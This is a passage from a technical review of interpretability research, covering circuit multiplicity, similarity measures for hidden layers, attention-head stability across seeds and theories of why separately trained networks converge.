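The kind of intervention also matters. In another of Yavuz's experiments, setting 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B to zero cut the right answer's lead on questions about capital cities by 27%. Replacing their activations with those from other capital questions had almost no effect, because the activations were nearly the same for every question. The model needed these neurons to be active, but there was no evidence that they carried information about a particular city.

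Changing one component at a time can miss causes. When several causes are each enough to produce an effect, removing any one of them changes nothing, which *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) calls overdetermination. Researchers then have to test combinations of components, and the number of combinations doubles with each extra component. There are 4,096 subsets of twelve neurons and about 2 × 10⁴³ subsets of the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small.

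Picking the simplest circuit doesn't always settle the choice between explanations. The two pairs in the four-neuron network, for example, have the same number of neurons and connections. In GPT-2, Chen and colleagues found a circuit for the name task with only three connections, and still found good circuits after ruling out any one of those connections. Even when one circuit is the smallest that gives the right answers, it may leave out much of what the full network does.

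The remaining option is to accept several explanations and choose one for the purpose at hand. Any of the six circuits predicts the four-neuron network's answers, but only the full description predicts which deletions would leave those answers unchanged. People must then say what an explanation is for and give up the claim to have found *the* mechanism. This is harder to accept when an explanation has official consequences. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varies seven defensible choices in the analysis and traces their effects through to a regulatory statement. It reports that its circuits, unlike those of Makou and colleagues, were not functionally interchangeable, so it matters which one a company files.

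### A baseline for comparing networks

The variation among circuits from one network provides a baseline for judging differences between networks. Researchers can extract several circuits from each network, using the same method, kind of inputs and threshold throughout. If circuits from different networks differ no more than circuits from the same network, the comparison provides no evidence of different mechanisms. For Pythia-1.4B on the copying task, an overlap of 0.37 with another network's circuit would therefore be unremarkable.

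The baseline overlap between circuits depends heavily on the search method, so a baseline from one method can't be used to interpret results from another. Repeated runs of ACDC on one model gave overlaps of 0.385 or more, but Chen and colleagues' search, which penalised overlap, gave overlaps as low as 0.041 within GPT-2.

Heads and neurons are numbered arbitrarily in networks trained from different seeds, so researchers have to match them before counting shared connections. Mistakes in the matching lower the overlap between networks but not within them. Measures that need no matching avoid this problem. For example, He, Wu and colleagues compared the success rates of the best pairs of heads they found in each GPT-2 model. They tested every combination of each model's 14 most influential heads, so the large gap between OpenAI's model and the others is unlikely to come from an unstable search.

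A difference larger than the baseline doesn't prove that the mechanisms differ. Changing the frequency band altered the Pythia circuits slightly more than repeating the extraction did, yet the circuits remained largely interchangeable. Makou and colleagues therefore recommend testing each circuit under the other's conditions before drawing conclusions from its structure.

High overlap between circuits is also hard to interpret without a baseline. According to *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), circuits made of whole components recur across examples of a task, but circuits for unrelated tasks also overlap substantially because they use largely the same MLP blocks. Circuits made of individual neurons are specific to a task but vary from one example to the next. Two networks could therefore appear to match at the component level only because most circuits overlap at that level.

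The XOR networks show why the baseline matters. Searching two copies of the four-neuron network could yield circuits with no neuron in common, but searching one copy twice could do the same, so the lack of overlap would not show that the copies differ. In each of the original two-neuron networks, only the complete pair of neurons gives all the right answers, so the baseline overlap is 1. The difference between their circuits is therefore a real difference between the networks.

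## How alike hidden layers and circuits are across models

A similarity score for two hidden layers or an overlap between two circuits means little without a baseline. The similarity score also depends on which differences the measure ignores. Studies of trained networks support four claims to different degrees: that networks hold the same information, arrange their inputs in the same geometry, have matching individual neurons or features, and use the same circuits. The evidence is strongest for shared information and broad geometry, mixed for neurons and features, and most limited for circuits.

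### What each measure ignores

Researchers compare two layers by feeding the same inputs to both networks and recording the activations. In *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning*, Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla (2025) fit a transformation that maps one layer's activations onto the other's, then compute the correlation on inputs not used in the fitting. They do this three times, allowing any linear map, then only rotations and reflections (the Procrustes method), then only a reordering of the neurons.

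Other measures compare relations among inputs, so they need no transformation between layers. CKA uses the dot products between all pairs of inputs. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) ranks the distances between all pairs of inputs in each layer and correlates the two rankings. Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap finds each input's k nearest neighbours in each layer and averages the fraction that the layers share.

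Godfrey and colleagues used model stitching, which tests whether the early layers of one network still work when a connecting layer joins them to the later layers of another.

| Measure | Differences it ignores |
| --- | --- |
| Linear regression | Any invertible linear map |
| Procrustes | Rotations and reflections |
| CKA | Rotations, reflections and uniform scaling |
| RSA | Any change that keeps the distances in the same order |
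| Nearest-neighbour overlap | Any change that keeps each input's neighbours, such as moving whole clusters |
| Stitching | Anything the connecting layer can undo, and any information the later layers don't need |
| Neuron matching | The order of the neurons |

*Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (Wu and Khosla, 2026) uses two simulations to show how far RSA over all pairs of points can differ from RSA over near neighbours. Each simulation compares two layers on 20 points in five classes. In the first, the layers arrange the members of each class identically but put the classes in different places. RSA is 0.14 over all pairs and 1.00 over near neighbours. In the second, the layers put the classes in the same places but shuffle the members within each class. RSA is then 0.93 over all pairs and −0.16 over near neighbours.

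Something like the second simulation can happen whenever the test inputs span many categories. *Dogs aren't Cars* argues that CKA mixes agreement on categories with agreement on individual images, and that agreement on categories dominates the score. Two networks can then score highly because both separate dogs from cars, even if they differ in which dogs they represent as similar. In the paper's vision experiments, the lowest-capacity models were the most alike under CKA.

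### Huh and colleagues' measurements

Much of the recent work responds to *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* by Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024). They measured nearest-neighbour overlap among 78 vision models on photographs of scenes, and grouped the models by how well they performed on a range of other visual tasks. The models that could do more of these tasks agreed more with one another than the weaker models did.

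Huh and colleagues also compared vision models with language models, using pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours overlapped with those of the vision models. The overlap reached only 0.16 out of a possible 1, which is fewer than two in every ten neighbours. They leave open whether the rest is noise or a real difference. More detailed captions raised the overlap, so part of the gap is probably due to captions leaving out much of what is in the pictures.

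### Correcting for chance

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two reasons why larger networks can get higher similarity scores without being more alike.

Wider layers can have higher CKA even when they are unrelated. If two layers of d neurons each contain only independent random noise, their CKA over n inputs is about d/(d + n). For 1,024 inputs, this gives 0.5 if the layers have 1,024 neurons and 0.8 if they have 4,096. The expected overlap between the k nearest neighbours in unrelated layers is k/(n − 1) whatever the width, or about 0.01 for ten neighbours and 1,024 inputs.

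The other is depth. Many studies, including Huh and colleagues' comparison of vision with language, test every layer of one model against every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs of layers and two 48-layer networks have 2,304, so the deeper pair is more likely to get a high score by chance.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both by shuffling one network's inputs, which pairs its activations for one picture with the other network's activations for an unrelated caption. They repeat the whole calculation for many shuffles, including the search for the best pair of layers. The score that only 5% of shuffles exceed is the threshold. They rescale the scores so that the threshold becomes 0 and a perfect score stays at 1. If the raw CKA is 0.85 and the threshold is 0.80, the calibrated score is 0.25.

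They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. Calibration lowered the correlation between linear CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39 for the Procrustes distance but stayed near 0.85 for nearest-neighbour overlap. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) likewise describes the link between performance and similarity as limited to nearest-neighbour overlap.

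As vision and language models improve, they therefore become more alike in which items they represent as neighbours. A version of CKA that counts only close pairs showed no similarity after calibration, so the models don't become more alike in how far apart those neighbours are. These results concern how similarity between vision and language models changes with ability, and they don't imply that two language models have different overall geometry.

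### Broad layout and close neighbours in language models

Wu and Khosla compared 16 language models from several families, mostly at the next-to-last layer. On two collections of web text, RSA was about 0.53 over all pairs of texts. It was 0.31 when they counted only pairs in which one text was among the other's closest 20%, and about 0.10 when they narrowed this to the closest 0.5%.

This does not necessarily contradict Gröger and colleagues, who found the more robust agreement among neighbours. They tracked how agreement changes as models improve, while Wu and Khosla compared near and distant pairs within the same models. Their scores also differ, since nearest-neighbour overlap depends only on which texts are close, whereas Wu and Khosla's score depends on the order of the distances among close texts. Gröger and colleagues found no agreement on small distances either. Part of the drop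 may also be statistical, because close pairs have similar distances and a small disturbance is enough to change their order.

Wu and Khosla then altered the sentences that one of the two models received, to find out what the agreement depended on.

| Change to one model's sentences | RSA, original sentences | RSA, altered sentences |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Paraphrase them | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| Scramble the word order | 0.47 | 0.22 |
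| Change the negation, as from "Nobody is riding" to "A person is riding" | 0.43 | 0.18 |

RSA hardly changed when the two models received sentences with the roles reversed, such as "The president advised the doctor" for one and "The doctor advised the president" for the other. Much of the agreement on those sentences therefore comes from the words they share. Even when both models received lists of made-up words, RSA was 0.31. Two models can thus have similar geometry without interpreting a sentence in the same way.

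### Agreement by depth in vision networks

Kapoor and colleagues compared pairs of networks trained from different random seeds for each of four convolutional image classifiers, which apply the same small filters across the whole image. On all three of their measures, agreement was highest in the earliest layers and declined with depth. This is the reverse of what one might expect from the exact theorem about equal outputs, which applies to the last layer.

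Reported agreement was above 0.5 in the deeper layers, although neuron-matching scores fell as low as 0.2 in some layers. At a correlation of 0.5, one layer accounts for only about a quarter of the variance in the other. Vision transformers and convolutional networks trained on unlabelled images showed the same decline.

Linear maps did only slightly better than rotations and reflections. A linear map could have improved the fit by stretching some directions and shrinking others, so the small gain is evidence that the networks share geometry as well as information. Unlike Nelson and colleagues, Kapoor and colleagues tested each map on data not used to fit it, so a more flexible map didn't automatically score higher.

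Some of the agreement between early layers exists before training. The average Procrustes score in trained networks was about 2.5 times that in untrained networks for the first half of the layers, and about 6 times for the second half. Later layers agree less than early ones, but more of their agreement comes from training.

On 17 sets of altered images, the early layers of two networks trained from different random seeds agreed about as well as on ordinary photographs, but the later layers agreed less. Agreement in the later layers was higher on the sets that the networks classified more accurately. Measured agreement in the later layers therefore depends on the test images.

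Huh and colleagues describe a 2015 stitching study by Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi, which also found that the early layers of convolutional networks were more interchangeable than the later ones. When Kapoor and colleagues compared different convolutional architectures, layers at similar depths matched best, and agreement again declined towards the last layers.

### Agreement by depth in language models

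Language models don't show one consistent trend. Kapoor and colleagues compared Pythia-160M models trained from different seeds and found high agreement at all depths, with nearly identical linear and Procrustes scores. Layers at similar depths matched best, both in that comparison and in one between Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M.

Wolfram and Schein (2025), in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, tested this on a larger scale. They gave 2,048 web texts to 24 language models from five developers, ranging from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. For every pair of models, they compared each layer of one with each layer of the other by measuring how much each text's ten nearest neighbours overlapped in the two layers.

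For one example article, about ice climbing, layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B and layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B had seven of ten neighbours in common, and layer 30 of Llama and layer 40 of Gemma had six. Layers 10 and 30 of Llama had none in common. These two Llama layers were thus more similar to the Gemma layers at corresponding depths than to each other.

In all 276 pairs of models, layers roughly the same fraction of the way through generally overlapped more than other layers did. The depths didn't match exactly. Layer 10 of Llama, about a third of the way through, corresponded to layer 20 of Gemma, nearly halfway through. The early layers of Llama-3.1-70B, which has 80 layers, corresponded almost one to one with those of Mistral-7B, which has 32, while many middle layers of the larger model corresponded to a few in the smaller one.

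Wolfram and Schein found that the best-matching layers overlapped by about the same amount at every depth, including the middle of the network, where no theorem guarantees agreement. But the shared neighbours may reflect superficial features. For example, many of the texts that both models placed near the climbing article at the earlier depth ended with an invitation to follow someone on Twitter.

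Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, instead found that similarity between models fell steeply from earlier to later layers. They gave 14 instruction-tuned models 800 questions about mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions. They split each model at the first layer from which a linear classifier could predict, better than chance, whether the model would answer correctly. Across the 91 pairs of models, the average CKA was 0.875 before this point and 0.274 after it.

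The early score is weak evidence of learned agreement, because models with random weights had a CKA of 0.864 with one another, compared with 0.612 for trained models. Kapoor and colleagues found the opposite in vision networks, where training raised agreement. Usama and Chang also didn't calibrate CKA for width, and their models have more neurons per layer than the experiment has questions. The fall is harder to dismiss, because 89 of the 91 pairs had a gap of more than 0.40.

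Different inputs may explain much of the disagreement between the two studies. Wolfram and Schein also compared Gemma-2-9B with its instruction-tuned version. The two models' layers matched closely at all depths on web text, but the later layers matched much less on prompts that asked the model to do something. Usama and Chang's questions are more like those prompts than like web text, and each developer's instruction tuning could have changed the later layers differently.

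By contrast, the GPT-2 models that Roeder and colleagues compared were most similar at the last layer. So there is no established pattern for how similarity between language models changes with depth. There is better evidence that matching layers in two models tend to be at similar relative depths.

Agreement between models' early layers depends mainly on which words are present, while agreement between later layers depends more on how those words fit together. In the first layers of the models Wu and Khosla studied, scrambling the sentences given to one model hardly reduced agreement, and scrambled sentences matched the originals better than paraphrases did. Through the middle layers, paraphrases matched the originals increasingly well and overtook scrambled sentences.

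### Seeds and architectures

Most of these language models are transformers trained on similar text, so their agreement doesn't show whether models with very different designs would also agree. *Cross-Architecture CKA Reveals Where Sequence Models Converge and Diverge* compares transformers with two kinds of recurrent network on small artificial tasks. On strings of nested brackets, the CKA score was 0.90 between the recurrent networks and 0.55 to 0.68 between recurrent networks and transformers.

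The recurrent networks also performed much better than the transformers, so the lower score may reflect that difference in performance. CKA between different architectures was still moderate when all of them performed near chance. Those networks can't have shared a correct solution, so their similarity must have come from something else, such as the structure of the inputs or a shared shortcut.

Models may also share information that has little effect on their answers. Usama and Chang trained a classifier to predict from one model's activations whether that model would answer correctly, then applied it to other models. It was right 66% of the time, only slightly better than the 62.9% achieved by always choosing the more common outcome. Removing the relevant directions from the activations changed between 1.5% and 5.5% of the answers, depending on the test.

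### Neurons and sparse features

Two layers can match after a rotation even if no neuron in one resembles any neuron in the other. *Convergent Learning* (2015), an early study of vision networks, found that some but not all features appeared reliably in several networks. It also found that groups of neurons often spanned the same subspace in different networks, even though the individual neurons differed.

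Kapoor and colleagues tested whether individual neurons matter by randomly rotating a layer of one network before matching neurons. If the networks shared only a subspace, the rotation would make no difference on average. The table gives the lowest and highest matching scores across each network's layers.

| Network | Original neurons | After random rotation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-18 | 0.20 to 0.72 | 0.15 to 0.58 |
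| ResNet-50 | 0.23 to 0.79 | 0.14 to 0.74 |
| VGG-16 | 0.29 to 0.75 | 0.18 to 0.60 |
| VGG-19 | 0.29 to 0.80 | 0.17 to 0.56 |

Rotation lowered the score in almost every layer, so individual neurons are similar to some extent across separately trained networks. Rotation made no detectable difference in vision transformers. This contrast is consistent with the symmetries of the two designs, since a transformer's residual stream, unlike a ReLU layer, can be rotated freely.

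Huh and colleagues cite a 2023 study that found "Rosetta neurons", individual neurons that respond to the same patterns in a range of vision models. But finding some shared neurons is a much weaker result than matching most of the neurons in a layer.

In language models, researchers often look for features that are combinations of neurons. They usually do this with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rebuild a layer's activations from a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Wolfram and Schein mention a study that used this method to compare Pythia-160M with Mamba-130M, which isn't a transformer, and found that layers at similar depths tended to be more alike.

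However, the autoencoder has its own random seed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, lists instability across seeds among the known failures of sparse autoencoders. As with circuits, a mismatch between two models therefore means little unless we know how much the results vary within a single network.

### Attention heads across seeds

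*Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (Bali, Stanley and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of attention heads across seeds. They trained language models with 26 designs, using 50 seeds for each design with two, four or eight layers and five seeds for each 12-layer design, the size of GPT-2 small.

For each attention head in one network, the researchers searched the same layer of each network trained from a different seed for the head with the most similar attention patterns over 100 prompts. The head's stability is the average similarity of these best matches. The researchers could compare attention patterns directly because the patterns don't depend on a network's arbitrary coordinates.

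Heads in the middle layers were the least stable. In an eight-layer model with eight heads per layer, average stability was 1.0 in the first layer and about 0.70 in the fifth. The difference between the most and least stable layers was larger in deeper models. When Bali and colleagues let a head match heads in any layer, most best matches still came from a similar depth, but the matches for middle-layer heads were more spread out.

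Stability varies with depth partly because matches are easier to find in some layers. Heads in early and late layers resembled the other heads in their own layer, so each had several good candidate matches in a model trained from another seed. Middle-layer heads were more distinctive. A model's first layer could therefore have high stability simply because its heads all do much the same thing.

Stability also fell sharply as prompts grew from 5 to 50 tokens. Some of this fall may occur because the first token can attend only to itself, so its attention pattern is the same in every head. That token makes up more of the comparison in a short prompt. Still, the fall suggests that scores from short prompts overstate how alike the heads are.

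Attention heads in the middle layers varied across models, while the residual stream was consistently more stable. Bali and colleagues measured the residual stream with CKA and the heads by the similarity of their attention patterns, so the two sets of numbers aren't on the same scale. But varied heads and a more stable residual stream are what one would expect if different heads add up to a similar total.

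The unstable heads also contribute to the model's predictions. When the researchers deleted heads one at a time, the less stable heads tended to matter more, relative to their neighbours, in later layers than in early ones, though the correlations were small and noisy.

The same architecture can show more or less agreement between seeds depending on how it is trained. Switching to AdamW, a version of the Adam optimiser that handles weight decay separately, made heads considerably more stable in the deeper models and left their predictions about equally good.

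### Circuits that recur

The idea that circuits recur across models began with vision networks. In 2020, Chris Olah and colleagues argued that different networks develop the same features, such as neurons that detect curves, and connect them in similar ways. In language models, the best-known example is the induction head. It finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and attends to the token that came next, so after "A B … A" it makes B more likely. It usually depends on a head in an earlier layer that attends from each token to the one before it.

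*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) tracked attention heads that attend to the preceding token, and found that they emerged at roughly the same point in training across several seeds of Pythia-14M. Pythia-14M is a small model and these heads are simple, so the result may not extend to more complicated circuits.

*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) studied Pythia models of different sizes at 154 points in training. Abilities such as indirect-object identification tended to appear after the same number of training tokens regardless of model size. Similar timing of behaviour doesn't by itself establish a shared circuit, so the study also examined the circuits for this and another task to check that they resembled those known from other models.

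The results of these studies are closer to weak universality than to strong universality. The same type of head recurs in the same place in the computation, but the particular heads differ from seed to seed. The number of heads needed to produce an answer can also differ, as in the GPT-2 models that He, Wu and colleagues tested on indirect objects.

The examples are also a biased sample, because researchers usually discover a circuit in one model and then look for it in others, so few of the known examples appear in only one seed. Bali and colleagues avoided this bias by scoring every head, whatever its function, and found much less agreement in the middle layers than the famous examples suggest. But they compared only where heads attend, and two heads with the same attention pattern can write different information to the residual stream. No comparison of similar size has tested whether complete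 circuits, including what each component writes and which later components use it, match across seeds.

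## What could explain agreement inside networks

Separately trained networks often have similar hidden layers, and some types of attention head recur from seed to seed. The case for seeking a special explanation has three steps:

1. Equal output distributions fix only the last layer, up to a linear map.
2. The hidden layers and circuits of separately trained networks agree more than chance would produce.
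3. So something other than equal outputs produces the agreement.

Similar outputs don't generally imply similar internal activations, since linear networks can have equal outputs and very different hidden layers. Huh and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Balestriero and Baraniuk that they do, which would contradict the claim that outputs fix only the last layer. There are theorems showing that outputs constrain the hidden layers of tanh and ReLU networks, but they require equal outputs on every possible input and, usually, no spare neurons.

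Some of the agreement could also come from how it is measured. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) says the apparent convergence depends crucially on the measure, and *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) notes that chance correlations may account for some of it. But chance doesn't explain why trained vision networks match each other several times better than untrained ones do on images held out from the fitting. There is much less evidence of agreement between complete circuits.

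Outputs can narrow the choice of hidden layer without fixing it, because a hidden layer must represent inputs differently if they need different outputs. Equal outputs may therefore explain part of the agreement inside networks, but they can't explain all of it, because some networks agree inside even though they were never trained to give the same outputs.

### Shared data

Two networks may agree because their data have the same statistics. Huh and colleagues derive this for contrastive learning, which trains a network to tell whether two observations occurred close together. The network judges a pair by the dot product of its representations, and the best possible network satisfies

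f(a) · f(b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))] + constant,

where P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur together. If every event in the world produces exactly one picture and one caption, these probabilities are the same for pictures as for captions. A network for images and a network for text then have the same dot products.

This derivation constrains f more than the theorem about softmax outputs does. With softmax, a change in g can cancel any invertible linear change in f. Here f is on both sides of the dot product, so only a rotation or reflection of f leaves every dot product unchanged. The derivation doesn't cover earlier layers, though, because f is the layer that the training objective uses directly. Huh and colleagues also acknowledge that the argument is exact only when no information is lost, which isn't true of real captions.

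Symmetries in the data can explain particular shapes in a network's representations. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) observe that how often two months occur together in text depends only on the interval between them. A 12 × 12 table of these frequencies is therefore a sum of waves around the year, like the waves in modular addition. If neighbouring months occur together most often, the strongest wave has a period of one year, and its cosine and sine place the months on a circle. Karkada and colleagues prove results of this kind for word embeddings and find the same shapes in large language models.

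*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) extends the theory to other symmetries. If a group of operations leaves the co-occurrence statistics of some words unchanged, their embeddings consist of entries from the group's irreducible representations. The theory reproduces the sphere on which language models place celestial objects.

The circle of months survived when Karkada and colleagues removed every sentence that mentioned two months together. They explain this by a hidden variable, possibly the time of year, that also affects which other words occur near each month. This explanation would fail if the circle still survived after removing every trace of the seasons from the text.

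### Many tasks

Huh and colleagues' "multitask scaling hypothesis" is that fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so a network trained on more tasks has fewer possible solutions. *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (Park, 2026) tested this on transformers that learned geography without a map. Each of 5,075 real cities had an arbitrary ID. Seven tasks asked for geometric facts, such as the distance between two cities or whether two line segments cross, and the training data contained only IDs and answers.

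Models trained on one task usually became accurate, but their hidden layers varied considerably, even between models trained on the same task with different seeds. Models trained on two or three tasks had much more similar hidden layers. When two such models had no task in common, their average CKA was still about 0.85 in layers 4 to 6. Single-task models were about as accurate, so higher accuracy doesn't explain the greater similarity.

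The hypothesis also predicts that agreement should keep rising as tasks are added, because each task excludes more solutions. Agreement rose in layer 3 between two tasks and three, but levelled off in layers 4 to 6. All the models had the same architecture, so the experiment isolates the effect of the tasks but doesn't show whether different designs would converge too.

Counting solutions can't explain everything, because the later layers can undo an invertible map T of a hidden layer however many tasks the network performs. More tasks may force a hidden layer to contain the cities' coordinates, but the layer could still stretch or distort them. CKA is sensitive to such distortions, so something else must favour similar geometry.

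A stricter test would give each task its own unrelated set of coordinates for the same city IDs. If the models still converged, the reason couldn't be that their tasks describe a common world.

### Capacity and simplicity

Huh and colleagues also propose that larger models are more likely to contain the best solution, so different large models are more likely to find the same one. This "capacity hypothesis" mainly concerns the function a network computes. They concede that networks with the same mapping on the training data can still develop distinct representations. Theiss and colleagues showed that wider networks have more room for such differences.

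Huh and colleagues therefore also propose a "simplicity bias", meaning that networks tend towards simple fits to the data, larger networks more strongly. The bias may come from explicit penalties such as weight decay, or from training itself. If they are right, agreement should increase with network size even after correcting for chance. Gröger and colleagues' calibration supports this for nearest neighbours in vision and language models, but much less for overall geometry.

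The hypothesis is hard to test without a definition of "simple". One option is to call a solution simple if its weights are small, which makes exact results possible.

### Weight decay and the largest margin

In *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023) worked out which networks a preference for small weights selects on modular addition. A network's margin is the smallest gap, across all inputs, between the right answer's score and the highest score of any wrong answer. Scaling up the weights widens this gap, so they compare networks whose weights have the same total size. By an earlier theorem, as a penalty on the weights weakens, the margin of the best solutions approaches the largest possible for weights of that size.

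Their networks have one hidden layer with a squaring activation. A neuron has three lists of weights, u, v and w, and adds

(u(a) + v(b))² w(c)

to the logit of c. The argument that such networks use every frequency has four steps:

1. Average the right answer's lead over all inputs and all wrong answers. The terms u(a)²w(c) and v(b)²w(c) favour no answer on average, so only 2u(a)v(b)w(c) matters.
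2. Write u, v and w as sums of waves. A frequency contributes only if all three lists contain it, and it contributes most when the phases of u and v add up to the phase of w.
3. If a frequency gets a share s of the neuron's squared weights, it contributes at most an amount proportional to s^(3/2). Dividing the weights equally between two frequencies gives 2 × (½)^(3/2), or 71% of what one frequency gives. Each neuron therefore does best with a single frequency.
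4. At the largest margin, the right answer leads every wrong answer by the same amount on every input. Apart from a constant for each input, the logits form a spike at c = a + b. A spike contains every frequency equally, and each neuron supplies only one, so every frequency needs at least one neuron.

For example, suppose the modulus is 7 and the frequencies have equal strengths that add up to 1. The smallest lead is 0.38 with frequency 1 alone, 0.80 with frequencies 1 and 2, and 1.17 with all three.

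Morwani and colleagues construct a network that attains the largest margin with eight neurons per frequency, so the theorem requires at least 4(p − 1) neurons. In experiments with modulus 71 and 500 neurons, the neurons were spread almost evenly over the frequencies, both in squaring networks and in ReLU networks with an ordinary penalty on squared weights. The ReLU neurons were not perfectly specialised, however.

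*Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2024) extends the theorem to sums of k numbers, using neurons that raise their input to the power k. The sufficient width is 2^(2k−2)(p − 1), so each extra number quadruples it. Li, Liang and colleagues trained a network of exactly this width, 2,944 neurons, to add four numbers modulo 47. The trained network used all 23 frequencies about equally.

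A network can give correct answers without specialised neurons. Morwani and colleagues also construct a network that looks up each answer with two neurons per input pair, and each neuron contains every frequency. For modulus 71 it needs 10,082 neurons, so the networks in their experiments were too small to implement this construction.

The prediction that wide networks use every frequency fails for Nanda and colleagues' transformers with modulus 113. These transformers have 512 MLP neurons, more than the 448 the theorem requires, but they used only three to five of the 56 frequencies. The theorem doesn't cover attention or training on part of the addition table. It also measures total weight size by adding the cubes of the neurons' sizes, whereas ordinary weight decay adds squares. A squaring neuron's contribution grows with the cube of its size, so a penalty on squares would favour a few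 large neurons and might reduce the number of frequencies.

A version of the theorem for other groups predicts that a wide enough network uses every nontrivial irreducible representation. For S₅, the network needs at least 1,190 neurons. The S₅ network that Chughtai and colleagues analysed in most detail had only 128, so its use of just two representations doesn't contradict the theorem.

When the theorem for modular addition applies, all largest-margin networks with the same total weight size have the same output distribution and the same set of frequencies. The preference for small weights then produces both the equal outputs and the agreement inside the networks.

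### Noise in gradient training

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) calculates each step from a small random batch of examples, so its steps remain noisy even at the lowest loss. Ziyin and Chuang (2025), in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, explain a theorem from *Neural Thermodynamics* (2025) about how this noise chooses among equally good solutions. To a first approximation, SGD minimises

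average loss + η · average of ‖∇ℓ‖²,

where η is the step size and ∇ℓ is the gradient for one example. The extra term favours solutions at which individual examples pull only weakly on the weights.

In a deep linear network, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ leaves the loss unchanged but changes the gradients, because each layer's gradient depends on the other layer's weights. Only one balance between the layers, up to rotation, minimises the extra term. With two layers and equal, independent noise in every output, the term is a weighted sum of ‖W₁X‖² and ‖W₂‖². Minimising it therefore gives the same hidden geometry, up to scale, as robustness to noise in the weights.

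The theorem compares two deep linear networks that may differ in depth and width. Each sits between fixed invertible matrices, which represent the rest of a larger network. The two networks may receive the same inputs in different linear encodings. If both minimise the extra term among all perfect solutions, every hidden layer of one matches every hidden layer of the other up to rotation and scale. Ziyin and Chuang stress that none of Huh and colleagues' three hypotheses can explain this, since the competing solutions all compute the same function and there is no second task.

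With weight decay, the match is no longer perfect. Suppose two networks must return a pair of independent numbers (x₁, x₂) with equal variance, but network B receives the first number multiplied by 10. The table gives their hidden layers, up to rotation and scale.

| What selects the solution | Network A | Network B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient noise | (x₁, x₂) | (x₁, x₂) |
| Weight decay | (x₁, x₂) | (3.2x₁, x₂) |

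Removing the noise also breaks the match. Gradient descent with infinitely small steps preserves certain differences between the layers' weights, so the final hidden layers depend on the starting weights. Invertible changes to the inputs preserve the match, but the account predicts that invertible changes to the labels break it. Experiments have not yet confirmed this prediction, and testing it could refute the account.

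The proof identifies the minimum of an approximate objective but doesn't show that SGD reaches it. It also assumes that the remaining errors are independent of the inputs. Its strongest consequence, that all the middle layers match, fails in real language models, where layers at similar depths match much better than layers far apart. The middle layers match in the linear model because they only rotate their input, and layers that compute something more are more likely to differ.

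### Architecture

Architecture can cause agreement by limiting what a network can represent. The clearest evidence comes from Wen and colleagues' bracket transformers, in which restricting the first layer made attention patterns vary far less between seeds. Architecture also affects what kind of agreement is possible, as the contrast between ReLU layers and the residual stream shows. If a network is identifiable, symmetry in its function forces symmetry in each layer.

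If architecture matters, networks of different designs trained on the same data should agree less than networks of one design trained from different seeds. The comparison of recurrent networks with transformers on nested brackets suggests they do, but the designs also differed in accuracy. Huh and colleagues add that researchers share design preferences and that the available hardware suits some designs better than others. Some of the agreement among current models may therefore reflect choices people made before training.

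### Changing only the learning rule

In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) kept the task, data, architecture and starting weights fixed and changed the learning rule, which turns errors into weight updates. In grokking, or delayed generalisation, a network fits its training examples long before it can answer new ones. The networks had two hidden layers of 256 ReLU neurons and learned addition modulo 31 from 60% of the possible pairs.

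The standard rule was Adam with weight decay. The main alternative rescaled the gradients of the first hidden layer before passing them to Adam, so that every neuron's incoming weights received a gradient of the same size but kept its direction. To measure how many neurons a network used, Sager and colleagues calculated

(Σ aⱼ)² / Σ aⱼ²,

where aⱼ is the size of neuron j's outgoing weights. This effective number is 256 if all the sizes are equal and 1 if only one neuron has any outgoing weight.

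| | Standard rule | Equalised gradients |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Effective number of neurons | 154 | 254 |
| Nearly unused neurons | 84 | 0 |
| Test accuracy | 99.8% | 97.6% |
| Share of neurons removable, smallest first, with accuracy above 90% | 62% | 20% |
| Passes through the data needed to learn subtraction afterwards | 640 | 1,540 |

The rescaling symmetry of ReLU neurons could make the effective number misleading, so Sager and colleagues also weighted each neuron by its average activation, which cancels any rescaling. By this measure, effective use of the layer rose from 34% to 81%.

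The rule can also reorganise a finished circuit. Switching a trained network to equalised gradients raised the effective share of neurons from 60% to more than 95% within 300 passes through the data, while test accuracy stayed above 98%. The balance between each neuron's gradient and its weight decay caused this change. Rescaling only the decay spread the circuit just as widely, but rescaling both together left it concentrated.

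Every training rule that generalised produced networks that used waves, and none produced networks that used the pizza algorithm. For both rules in the table, a formula made of waves in a + b − c, fitted to the logits for the training pairs, gave the right answer for every unseen pair. The formula explained only 57% of the variance of the logits under the standard rule and 42% with equalised gradients, so the networks share it only approximately. Measured by correlation, changing the rule affected the logits no more than changing the seed did. Logits from networks trained with different rules correlated at 0.43 to 0.47, and logits from different seeds under the standard rule correlated at 0.45.

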